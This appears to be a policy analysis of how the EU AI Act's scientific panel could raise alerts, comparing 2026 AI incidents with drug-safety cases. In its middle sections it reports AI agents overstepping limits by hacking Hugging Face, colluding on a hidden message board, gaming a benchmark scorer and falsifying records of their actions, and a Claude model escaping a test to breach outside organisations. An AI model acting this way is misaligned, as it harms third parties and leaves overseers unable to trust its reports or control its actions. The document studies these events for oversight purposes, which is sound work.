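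The Office can bring in outside experts, and Mätzler reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. But a small team with two weeks to decide has an obvious reason to request information rather than run an evaluation, and perhaps to close an alert that would be hard to investigate. The panel can make both less likely by including test results in its alert that the Office can quickly reproduce.

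### Explaining and publishing the outcome

Article 19 doesn't require the Office to give reasons when it closes an alert, although the same Regulation does require reasons when the Office refuses a request for assistance. EU institutions have a general duty to give reasons for their decisions, but it is unclear whether closing an advisory body's alert counts as such a decision.

The Office also doesn't have to tell the Board about alerts it closes. It has to inform the Board about measures and report regularly on requests for assistance, but a closed alert could remain known only to the Office and the panel. If the Office gave no reasons for closing an alert, the panel couldn't tell whether it had found the evidence weak, already knew that the provider had fixed the problem, or had no staff free. The panel would need to know which to write a better alert next time.

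The public also might not see an alert. Article 12 lists what the secretariat must publish and does not name alerts. It does include "opinions or recommendations" that the panel gives as part of its tasks, which arguably covers alerts, since alerting the Office is one of those tasks. Even then, the secretariat could withhold anything that would disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's "strategic interests".

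The Office has good reasons not to publish every alert immediately. The annex to the water-plant alert would give attackers instructions, and publishing an alert with a 34% chance of being right would often damage a provider unfairly. But if the Office never published alerts or their outcomes, outsiders couldn't count how many had proved correct and would have little basis for deciding how seriously to take the next one.

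### No known alert so far

The panel had probably not issued an alert by late November 2026. Neither its official page nor the European Commission's account of the meeting on 23 November mentions one, and the Commission describes members as still scoping their initial work on subjects such as cyber risk, manipulation and loss of control. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the Office might not announce an alert.

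The Office has not needed a qualified alert to start investigating. Its inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, which Euronews called the first test of enforcement, has no known link to one. Suggesting questions to the Office, as panel members did for that inquiry, is faster than an alert and doesn't need 31 votes. But it works only when the Office wants the panel's help, and it sets no deadline for the Office to decide anything.

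### How much the panel depends on the AI Office

An alert matters most when the panel and the Office disagree, and the panel's dependence on the Office could then be a serious weakness. The Office helps run the secretariat, which manages members' conflicts of interest and monitors whether they follow the rules of procedure. The panel can adopt those rules only if the secretariat proposes and agrees to them. The Office therefore has a say in the rules for voting on alerts, including alerts it might not welcome.

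The Commission controls the choice of rapporteurs and access to company data, and presumably also decides whose terms to renew. A member who wants another term might hesitate to press an alert suggesting that the Office overlooked something in a Model Report. The Commission also has wider interests. According to the New York Times report that Uuk cites, its leaders had not decided by September whether to step up regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm.

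However, the Office can't veto an alert, and most members have other jobs that don't depend on the Commission. The Office may often welcome an alert, since the backing of 31 independent experts would help it justify an unpopular investigation.

The panel's dependence on the Office for company data is therefore more likely to weaken the evidence behind an alert than to prevent the alert. If the Office doubted a suspicion from the start, it could refuse to request the company's data and then close an alert based only on outside tests because the evidence was too weak.

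## What access added in the AI cases of 2026

In two cases in 2026, investigators from METR, the non-profit evaluator, saw company records that the panel couldn't see. One was the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and the other was Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research. Outsiders already knew something about both, so their knowledge can be compared with what the records added. The records added a lot each time, but readers can check much less of the added information in the Anthropic case.

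### What outsiders knew about the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had got into its systems, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were involved. According to The Decoder's summary of OpenAI's account, AI agents had broken in on their own to steal solutions for a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Its president, Greg Brockman, implied to Fortune (2026) that other models might also have been involved.

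By 29 July, Hugging Face had published a fuller report. As the victim, it could describe what the agents had done on its servers and how its own staff had responded. For example, it disclosed that it had first tried to fight the attack with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work, and had then switched to a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. But it could not see the agents' instructions or reasoning, which were on OpenAI's computers.

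Some of what people believed in July was wrong. Fortune reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", and people generally thought one or two agents had carried out the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). If the panel had drafted an alert that month, it might well have repeated both mistakes.

OpenAI disclosed at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August that its agents had coordinated through a secret message board. It published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. CyberScoop reports that the company traced the behaviour back to May and called it as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) as of security. OpenAI had asked outside advisers, including the security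 company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

OpenAI's account kept changing in the meantime. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists several updates, including one on the agents' limited use of four accounts on outside services. It reasonably argues that dated corrections are not a sign of bad reporting, but they are still awkward for a panel that has to decide what to put in an alert before they arrive.

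### What the investigators found

Also on 26 August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, described what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work at METR, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

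They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly took part. This is much stronger evidence of a general tendency in the models than one agent's misbehavior, which could be a fluke.

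The agents' main motive also differed from the one in the early reports. Roughly 30 to 40% of the tasks in the test were impossible to complete as instructed, by the benchmark authors' estimate. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Better protection for the answers might therefore not have prevented the attack.

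In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway, partly to help their "peers" cheat. About 7% of the transcripts also contained false records of the agents' own actions. The false records the investigators found were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the scorer, not people.

The table shows which records each finding depended on.

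| Finding | Made public | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| **An intruder broke into Hugging Face** | 16 July | The victim's logs |
| **The intruder was a group of OpenAI's agents** | 21 July | OpenAI's records, though the victim suspected a frontier lab |
| **Agents had used secret message boards since May** | August | OpenAI's training records, which the investigators did not check |
| **About 700 agents took part** | 26 August | The message board and transcripts |
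| **They mainly wanted to understand the scorer** | 26 August | The agents' messages and written reasoning |
| **They knew the attack was out of bounds** | 26 August | The agents' written reasoning |
| **Some falsified records of their actions** | 26 August | The transcripts |

### The limits of that access

OpenAI set the dates and agreed seven questions with the investigators, one of which it had added itself. It kept several subjects out of scope:

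- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
- how the behaviour arose in training
- how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked
- the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure

In July, according to The Decoder, METR had called for investigations into what motivates such behaviour and how training and deployment produce those motives. The investigators could say what the motives were but not how training produced them. Their report is therefore good evidence of what happened in one week but much weaker evidence of whether it will happen again.

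They could check to some extent whether OpenAI had given them everything relevant. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They later received 1,196, some of which they already had, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. To test how complete this set was, they took 100 random messages from the board and checked whether the transcripts included the agent that had written each one. They concluded that agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Even if they had found the agent for all 100 messages, up to 3% could still have been missing, by the rule of three.

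OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on site, but it invited them back twice, and each time they learned enough to expand and revise their report substantially. A panel rapporteur would probably get one written reply and have to start a new request to follow up. The rapporteur would also wait longer. The investigators published 28 days after reaching their agreement with OpenAI, whereas the hypothetical but fairly ordinary request to the AI Office described earlier took 85 days.

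Access also gave the three investigators more material than they could read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. The model had taken part in the attack, and it wrote well over a thousand pages, with errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but couldn't rule that out. A panel with the same data would face the same problem, probably with less computing power.

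OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. It removed some details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model. The investigators say the report notes any other redaction that mattered to their conclusions. Readers can't verify this, but the report contains enough evidence for them to judge most of the argument.

### What the UN's panel concluded from outside

The UN General Assembly's panel of 40 independent AI experts released a brief on the breach on 21 September. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, also sits on the EU panel. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), mentions no access to OpenAI's records. The experts apparently relied on published accounts and wider research, much as the EU panel would have to.

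They concluded that three conditions for losing control of AI had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. They thought the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been poor. They were more worried about today's training methods, which they said could produce agents that pursue their own goals, "knowingly" break safety rules and "conceal" what they have done. They did not predict a severe loss of control.

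The experts could hardly have justified the words "knowingly" or "conceal" in July, because the evidence for both was in the agents' reasoning and transcripts. They published 26 days after the investigators did. A panel without access can evidently reach serious, well-founded conclusions quickly once someone else has seen the records and written about them.

Their claim about training methods goes beyond the investigators' evidence, because OpenAI had excluded the origins of the behaviour from the investigation. The claim must therefore rest on OpenAI's own account or on other research. The press release also omits that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer. Someone who read only the press release might think the agents were hiding from their human overseers, which would be considerably more alarming.

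### The breaches at three other organisations

According to Constantin, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. No investigation of these breaches like the one at OpenAI seems to have been published. Outsiders therefore know how many organisations were affected and how Anthropic explains the breaches, but they have no independent account of what the model was trying to do or whether it knew it had left the test.

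That is roughly what people knew about OpenAI's agents in late July, and some of it later proved wrong. Anthropic's account may be accurate, but the panel would have to take it on trust or ask the AI Office to get the transcripts.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* makes both companies' incidents look less isolated. According to The Decoder, the report documents dozens more cases of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies. That pattern may be more useful for an alert about loss of control than further detail on any one breach.

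### How the EU followed up

In the week of 24 August, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, did not name the developers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered security against theft by people or by AI, access for outside evaluators, and the monitoring of released models. At the same time, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

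It is easy to confuse these requests with the later ones about specific incidents. The order seems to have been as follows.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| **Week of 24 August** | First formal requests, on general safety and security practices |
| **9 October** | The panel's special meeting on loss of control |
| **By 14 October** | News reports of requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the breaches |
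| **By 24 November** | News reports of further questions to both companies |
| **23 November** | The panel's second regular meeting |
| **Early December** | The Commission is assessing both companies' replies |

OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Constantin. It is unclear whether either company also received one of the August requests. At the 9 October meeting, Virkkunen said the first requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of. News reports five days later could therefore have been partly about the same letters. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests about the breaches to October.

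The panel's members contributed questions after their special meeting. According to the European Commission, these asked about "all instances" of breached containment, any effect on the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security practices. Uuk describes the November questions in almost the same words, so the panel's suggestions probably went into that round. They could instead have gone into an October request, if one was sent in the few days after the meeting.

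The panel's question about "all instances" is a good one, because OpenAI had kept the existence of a broader pattern out of the investigators' scope and only the companies can give a full count. But the panel was slow to ask it. The special meeting came twelve weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, and by then the public already had the investigators' report and the UN brief.

On 23 November, the AI Office invited members to suggest topics for the panel's future work. In early December, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to Stanciuc.

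### The dispute over the research exemption

The Commission may struggle to penalise either company for the breaches, because both companies' agents escaped during tests. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests, while the Commission argues that a provider's duties already apply at that stage.

Stanciuc summarises a somewhat different argument from Bloomberg's sources, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could then use the escape as evidence that the company had misjudged its risks, without having to show that the escape itself broke the Act. This argument seems most convincing where the company already sells a similar model, since it has to assess that model's systemic risks anyway and an escape in testing is relevant to them. It is a weaker answer to the objection where the company never meant to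 sell the model.

Both sides can use the investigators' findings. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on the unreleased model, which OpenAI told the investigators was a research model it had not intended for production. That is close to what the exemption seems designed for. But the other 5%, about 35 of the 700 agents, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. That is more than enough agents to matter if each was as capable as the attack suggests.

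OpenAI could reply that it had switched off Sol's cyber classifiers for the test, so customers were using a different version. The Commission could answer that the Act regulates the model and a provider has to consider what happens if the filters fail. The date Sol went on the EU market might also matter, since the attack took place shortly before OpenAI disclosed it.

The exemption looks fairly strong for the research model and much weaker for Sol. On Apollo Research's reading, the exemption for the research model would be weaker if OpenAI had used it for internal work. Outsiders can't see whether OpenAI did, and the investigators largely report what OpenAI told them about the model's status. Whether the exemption covers Anthropic may similarly depend on which Claude model escaped and whether it was already on sale.

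### How fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

AI companies increasingly use their models to help build the next ones. If this makes research faster, better models arrive sooner and may speed it up again. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. Unlike a hack, the process has no victim who could report it.

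METR studied the question at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed around 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

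METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score:

- Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
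- Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including other developers' models gave 1.4.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and the effects of the different causes are additive, the pace would have risen by about 20% without AI's help.

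#### What the internal data changed

The internal data changed the overall picture more than it changed the estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's report, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that someone looking only at public models could see an unchanged pace apart from a single jump when Anthropic released Mythos. Once the internal models were included, a single jump no longer explained the data. A one-off jump is much less worrying than a lasting acceleration because it gives no reason to expect further jumps.

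A well-informed outsider could have got fairly close to the headline figure. Anthropic's system cards had suggested a speed-up of at least 1.5, and later about 1.7. But close observers disagreed. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. A panel working from published data would probably have ended up with a range that included both slightly faster and nearly twice as fast.

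METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

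"Less than 2" is accurate for 1.97, but it doesn't tell a reader how close the figure was to 2. METR found that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A panel member could have read the public report carefully without learning of that possibility.

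Some flaws can be found with less access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not support its conclusion. Some of METR's objections concerned the argument itself, such as the small sample in a staff survey and the neglect of research that AI speeds up without fully automating it. An outside statistician might have raised these from a good public summary. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", which would have been hard to spot without seeing the answers. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field.

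#### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The concern is reasonable, particularly in a report about the dangers of moving too fast, but the redactions leave readers able to check only the weaker part of the case.

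They can examine the benchmark scores and the different ways of analysing them. They have to trust METR on two more important points:

- that AI is the main reason for the acceleration
- that no bottleneck is likely to slow it down soon

Even within METR there was some disagreement, and much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Outsiders can't tell how close the judgment was.

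METR's terms make its work somewhat more credible. It had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, but it uses free computing from them and needs their permission for future access. A sceptic could therefore still suspect it of being too gentle, though its criticism of Anthropic's public report counts against that suspicion.

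METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, which makes it a little less likely that they exaggerated the result. Anthropic's interests are harder to judge. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might be pleased to hear that its models were improving twice as fast.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and was one of the Hugging Face investigators, hadn't worked on the Anthropic assessment or seen the unredacted version, so she was in much the same position as a panel member would be. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra could compare METR's estimate with the company's definition, but she couldn't test the estimate. A panel member could make the same comparison but would know less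 about how far to trust the METR staff who made the estimate.

### Which tests the panel could have passed

The table gives a rough judgement of each case on the three tests for a credible warning, assuming the panel had been ready to work as soon as the information came out.

| Case | Noticing | Supporting the claim | Convincing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face** | Yes, but only after the attack | Enough for an alert from 21 July; much more from 26 August | Very likely |
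| **Anthropic's breaches** | Yes, once Anthropic disclosed them | Enough for an alert, using the company's account | Likely |
| **Research acceleration** | Yes, from public statements | Only partly, even after METR's report | Doubtful |

After OpenAI's admission, the panel would have had reason to suspect a concrete risk from an identified model. It could not have correctly identified the motive or the number of agents, but it could have issued an alert without either. Noticing the problem in May, when agents first began using secret message boards in training, would have been harder. Neither public information nor query access would have helped, but routine access might have, if somebody had been looking in the right place. OpenAI had all the records and still didn't notice the July attack while it was under way.

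The panel would have had little trouble being believed about either set of breaches, because the companies had admitted the basic facts. The Office was already asking questions, but the panel could have used an alert to suggest what else to ask, especially about similar incidents that nobody had disclosed. The alert would not have settled whether the Act covers internal tests.

The panel would have struggled much more with an alert about research acceleration. Faster research is not itself a harm, so the members would have had to explain how it creates a concrete risk in the EU, probably through loss of control. Anthropic could have pointed to the estimate of 1.4 and the uncertain link between benchmarks and real work. The panel could have cited METR in reply, but it couldn't have explained why METR trusted its higher estimate, because Anthropic had redacted most of the reasons.

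METR's report would make the missing evidence easier to request, though, because the rapporteur wouldn't have to guess what records exist. The request could name the unredacted report, the private version of the August risk report and particular items from METR's table. The AI Office would still have to decide that the panel needed them.

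## What medicine experts found with and without the raw data

For decades, drug-safety experts have also had to judge risks when companies hold much of the data. In the EU, a committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) regularly receives side-effect reports and can demand data from companies. Outside researchers have often had much less. They studied the diabetes drug rosiglitazone and the flu drug oseltamivir first from summaries and later from much fuller records, so their earlier and later conclusions can be compared.

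### How the EU's drug-safety committee works

The Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) monitors medicines after they go on sale. EU countries nominate most of its members, so it is closer to the regulators than the AI panel is. Its main source is EudraVigilance, a database of suspected side effects. EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) gives a total of 31.2 million reports on nearly 17.9 million cases. There are more reports than cases because many cases have follow-up reports.

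In 2025, drug companies sent about 86% of the reports on marketed medicines, and national authorities sent the rest. PRAC therefore also depends heavily on companies. But companies must by law pass on these reports, within 15 days for serious cases, and EMA can measure how often they are late. A company would also find it hard to hide a serious problem, because doctors and patients can report it to a national authority instead.

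EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) defines a safety signal as information suggesting that a medicine may have a previously unknown effect, or that a known effect has changed, for example by becoming more frequent. The link between the medicine and the effect must be "of sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory action". This threshold seems about as low as the AI panel's "reason to suspect".

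A signal goes through four main steps:

1. Detection: EMA, national authorities and companies look for unusual patterns in the database and elsewhere.
2. Validation: whoever found the signal checks whether the evidence justifies further analysis.
3. Confirmation: a PRAC member or the country responsible for the medicine decides, within 30 days, whether the committee should look at it.
4. Assessment: PRAC weighs all the available evidence and recommends what to do.

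Experts detect side effects partly by comparing how often a problem appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about all other drugs. Suppose 40 of a drug's 2,000 reports (2%) mention liver failure, compared with 0.5% of reports about other drugs (the numbers are invented). Liver failure is then four times as common in this drug's reports, which is a good reason to investigate. But the ratio can't be used to work out how many patients the drug harms, because the database doesn't include people who took it without trouble, and doctors report only some of the cases they see.

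EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) suggests validating a signal by checking whether the timing is consistent with the drug causing the reaction, whether the reaction stopped when the patient came off the drug, and whether something else could have caused it. The guideline also stresses that a confirmed signal doesn't mean the medicine caused the harm.

| Stage | Number in 2025 |
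|---|---|
| **New reports on marketed medicines** | 1,765,581 |
| **Potential signals that EMA reviewed** | 1,201 |
| **Signals that reached PRAC through EMA** | 33 |
| **Signals that reached PRAC through national authorities** | 27 |
| **PRAC assessments finished by the end of the year** | 39 |
| **Finished assessments that led to new product information or a wider review** | 27 |

By the end of the year, EMA had closed 894 of its 1,201 potential signals, or 74%, without validating them. This isn't considered a failure, since most early suspicions come to nothing. Even among the 39 signals that PRAC finished assessing, 12 led to nothing beyond routine monitoring. The AI panel would be doing well to match that rate, with about seven in ten of its alerts leading to action.

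The signals varied a lot in importance. One concerned eyelash growth in patients taking a cancer drug. Another, about elderly people who needed hospital treatment after a chikungunya vaccine, led the European Commission to start a wider review. According to EMA, analysis of the database was central to that case.

PRAC can also ask companies for more data without going through another office. Companies usually get two months to reply and PRAC then takes 60 days to assess the answer, so the whole process takes longer than the 85 days in the earlier example of a request to the AI Office. PRAC's advantage is that it already has a lot of evidence when it asks, so it knows much better what to ask for. It also publishes its agendas, minutes and recommendations every month, and outsiders can count how many signals led to a change.

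Companies rarely reported signals through one channel meant for them, a pilot scheme that ran from 2018 to 2025. They sent in 61 standalone signals from the database, of which regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one. Companies could also report a signal in a regular safety report or by applying to change the product information, so these figures aren't good evidence that they find few problems. Still, PRAC would have missed a great deal if it had relied on these notifications alone.

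### The alarm over rosiglitazone

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold the diabetes drug rosiglitazone as Avandia. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar, and sales peaked at about $3.3 billion in 2006. The early trials were too small to show how it affected the heart, although heart disease and strokes cause most deaths among people with diabetes.

*Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007), which raised alarm about the drug, combined the results of 42 trials without any special access. It used FDA documents, journal articles and GSK's online registry of trial summaries, which supplied 26 trials that had never appeared in a journal. GSK had agreed to publish such summaries in 2004 to settle a lawsuit in which New York's attorney general accused it of hiding results about another drug, an antidepressant.

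They reported their results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an event in two groups. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

- For heart attacks, the ratio was 1.43, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.03 to 1.98.
- For deaths from heart disease and related causes, it was 1.64, with an interval of 0.98 to 2.74.

The raw totals appear to point the other way. There were 86 heart attacks among 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone (0.55%) and 72 among 12,283 others (0.59%). But the trials differed in length and in how they divided their patients. In one large, long trial called ADOPT, about twice as many patients took the comparison drugs as took rosiglitazone, which adds heart attacks to the comparison total. Nissen and Wolski avoided this problem by comparing patients only within each trial:

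ln(odds ratio) = Σ(*O* − *E*) / Σ*V*

Here *O* is the number of heart attacks on rosiglitazone in a trial, *E* is the number expected if the drug made no difference, and *V* is the variance of *O*. The published confidence interval implies that Σ*V* is about 36, so patients on rosiglitazone had about 13 more heart attacks than expected. If roughly three of their 86 heart attacks had turned out to be something else, the result would no longer have been statistically significant.

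Nissen and Wolski acknowledged that they had no patient records and so didn't know how each trial had defined a heart attack, when the heart attacks happened, or whether patients who had one were also counted among the deaths. They urged GSK to give its data to an outside academic centre.

Other researchers soon tried different statistical methods. According to *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk*, a review of this class of drugs, the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant under some of these methods. Singh and Loke, replying to the reanalysis by Friedrich and colleagues (2009) in *Rosiglitazone*, said the increase in risk was similar whatever the method. Both can be true, because an estimate can stay much the same while its confidence interval shifts just enough to include 1, the value that means no difference in risk.

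#### What the regulators did

The FDA issued a safety alert about rosiglitazone in 2007, and Congress held hearings. *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (Wallach, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that GSK and the FDA faced questions about whether they should have released similar information earlier. In July 2007 an FDA advisory board voted 20 to 3 that the evidence indicated a higher risk, according to another review, *Thiazolidinediones*. The drug got a prominent warning about heart problems that year.

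The two regulators later made different decisions. EMA added warnings in 2007, and Europe suspended the drug in 2010. The FDA restricted it to specialist mail-order pharmacies, but lifted the restrictions in 2013 after a new review of RECORD, a trial the European regulator had requested in 2000.

The RECORD trial followed 4,447 patients for an average of 5.5 years. The rate of hospital stays or deaths from heart and circulatory disease was almost the same with and without rosiglitazone. For heart attacks alone, *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* gives a hazard ratio (a comparison of event rates over time) of 1.14, with an interval of 0.80 to 1.63, which is compatible with anything from a 20% lower rate to a 63% higher one. Experts at Duke University re-examined the data for the FDA and confirmed the original findings, according to *Rosiglitazone use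 and associated adverse event rates in Canada*. But they couldn't fix the trial's design, which many researchers had criticised.

### What the patient records changed

GSK opened a platform in 2013 through which outside researchers could apply for patient-level data. Wallach and colleagues used it to analyse 33 rosiglitazone trials with 21,156 patients. This let them count events themselves, and their counts often differed from GSK's summaries. Of the 29 trials that earlier analyses had also covered, 26 had more heart attacks in the patient data than in the summaries, and five had fewer deaths from heart disease and related causes.

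The estimates of heart attack risk changed less than one might expect.

| Analysis | Data | Ratio for heart attacks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| **Nissen and Wolski** | Summaries of 42 trials | 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98) |
| **Wallach and colleagues, with the 2007 method** | Patient records | 1.30 (1.02 to 1.67) |
| **Wallach and colleagues, with their preferred method** | Patient records | 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51) |
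| **The same, with more trials** | Patient records, plus summaries of other trials | 1.09 (0.88 to 1.35) |

The choice of method and trials affected the results at least as much as using patient records did. When trials had both patient records and summaries, the two gave broadly similar ratios of heart attacks between groups. That makes sense if the summaries missed about the same share of heart attacks in each group, say 20%, because the count would be too low but the ratio would hardly change.

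The clearest result was for heart failure (odds ratio 1.54, interval 1.14 to 2.09), which the FDA had already warned about in 2001 and 2006. Whether the drug caused heart attacks was still uncertain twenty years after its approval, even with the patient records.

#### A count that nobody could recheck

Using the patient records also led to errors. After the analysis came out, a reader asked whether it had missed some deaths. Wallach, Krumholz and Ross (2021) admit in *The opportunities (and challenges) of using shared clinical trial data* that they had undercounted deaths in four trials. For the largest, ADOPT, they had probably received an incomplete file of deaths. For the other three they had no such file, so they had searched the side-effect records for deaths, which different trials recorded in different ways.

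They couldn't determine exactly what had gone wrong. Their data agreement had ended around the time they submitted the article, and GSK was moving its data to a new platform. They could have applied for access again, but without the original files they couldn't tell whether the mistake was in those files or in their own analysis. They now recommend that researchers keep access for a reasonable time, such as five years after publication.

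The AI panel could easily have the same problem. A provider is most likely to challenge the numbers after the panel has used them in an alert, and by then the rapporteur's temporary access may have ended. If the rapporteur had miscounted the flagged conversations in the water-plant example, they might no longer be able to find out why.

### How fuller reports changed the view of oseltamivir

Governments stockpiled oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, partly because they hoped it would keep people with flu out of hospital. Much of the evidence came from a 2003 article by Kaiser and colleagues that pooled ten company trials. In that analysis, patients with confirmed flu who were given oseltamivir had 55% fewer chest complications that needed antibiotics. Only two of the ten trials had appeared in journals.

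Reviewers from Cochrane, a non-profit network that assesses medical evidence, relied on that article in 2006. Three years later, a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, asked how they could trust eight trials they hadn't been able to read. The reviewers asked for the data, didn't get enough to check the claim, and left the trials out of their next update. In the remaining published trials, the risk ratio for chest complications was 0.55, with a confidence interval of 0.22 to 1.35, so the drug might have prevented most complications or made them somewhat more common.

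The best estimate of the benefit was still large, and not much smaller than in the 2003 article. But without the unpublished trials, the reviewers had little reason to be confident in it. Hayashi had raised a justified doubt just by reading the list of references.

After a long public campaign, Roche released its full clinical study reports in 2013. These can run to thousands of pages and include the trial's plan, the forms that doctors filled in and detailed tables of results. The Cochrane reviewers published a new analysis in 2014, based on 20 oseltamivir trials with 9,623 participants. They found that in adults being treated for flu, the drug:

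- shortened symptoms by 16.8 hours (interval 8.4 to 25.1), from about 7 days to 6.3
- made no significant difference to hospital admissions
- increased nausea by 3.7 percentage points and vomiting by 4.6

Reported pneumonia fell by one percentage point, but the study reports showed that most trials hadn't properly verified the diagnosis. In the trials that used a more detailed form, the effect was not significant. Readers of a short journal article could hardly have discovered this.

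Critics replied that the reviewers had mixed patients who had flu with patients who only seemed to have it, whom an antiviral drug couldn't help. Dobson and colleagues published a different analysis in *The Lancet* in 2015, using patient-level data from nine trials. Roche had paid for the analysis through a foundation. Among patients with confirmed flu, symptoms ended about 25 hours sooner in those who took the drug. Chest complications that needed antibiotics fell from 8.7% to 4.9%, and hospital admissions from 1.7% to 0.6%.

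When Dobson and colleagues counted all the patients, they found that the drug shortened symptoms by 17.8 hours, very close to Cochrane's figure. So the two teams largely agreed about the symptom data but disagreed about which patients to count. Cochrane's approach better fits a doctor who can't test for flu, and the critics' approach better fits one who can. The dispute over hospital admissions is harder to resolve because few patients in these trials went to hospital.

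### Raising an alarm and measuring a risk

The 2007 analysis of rosiglitazone would easily have met the AI panel's legal standard for an alert, because it named a product and a serious harm and gave facts and reasons. The alarm was not a mistake, even though the risk estimate later fell, because millions of people were taking the drug and nobody had shown that it was safe for the heart.

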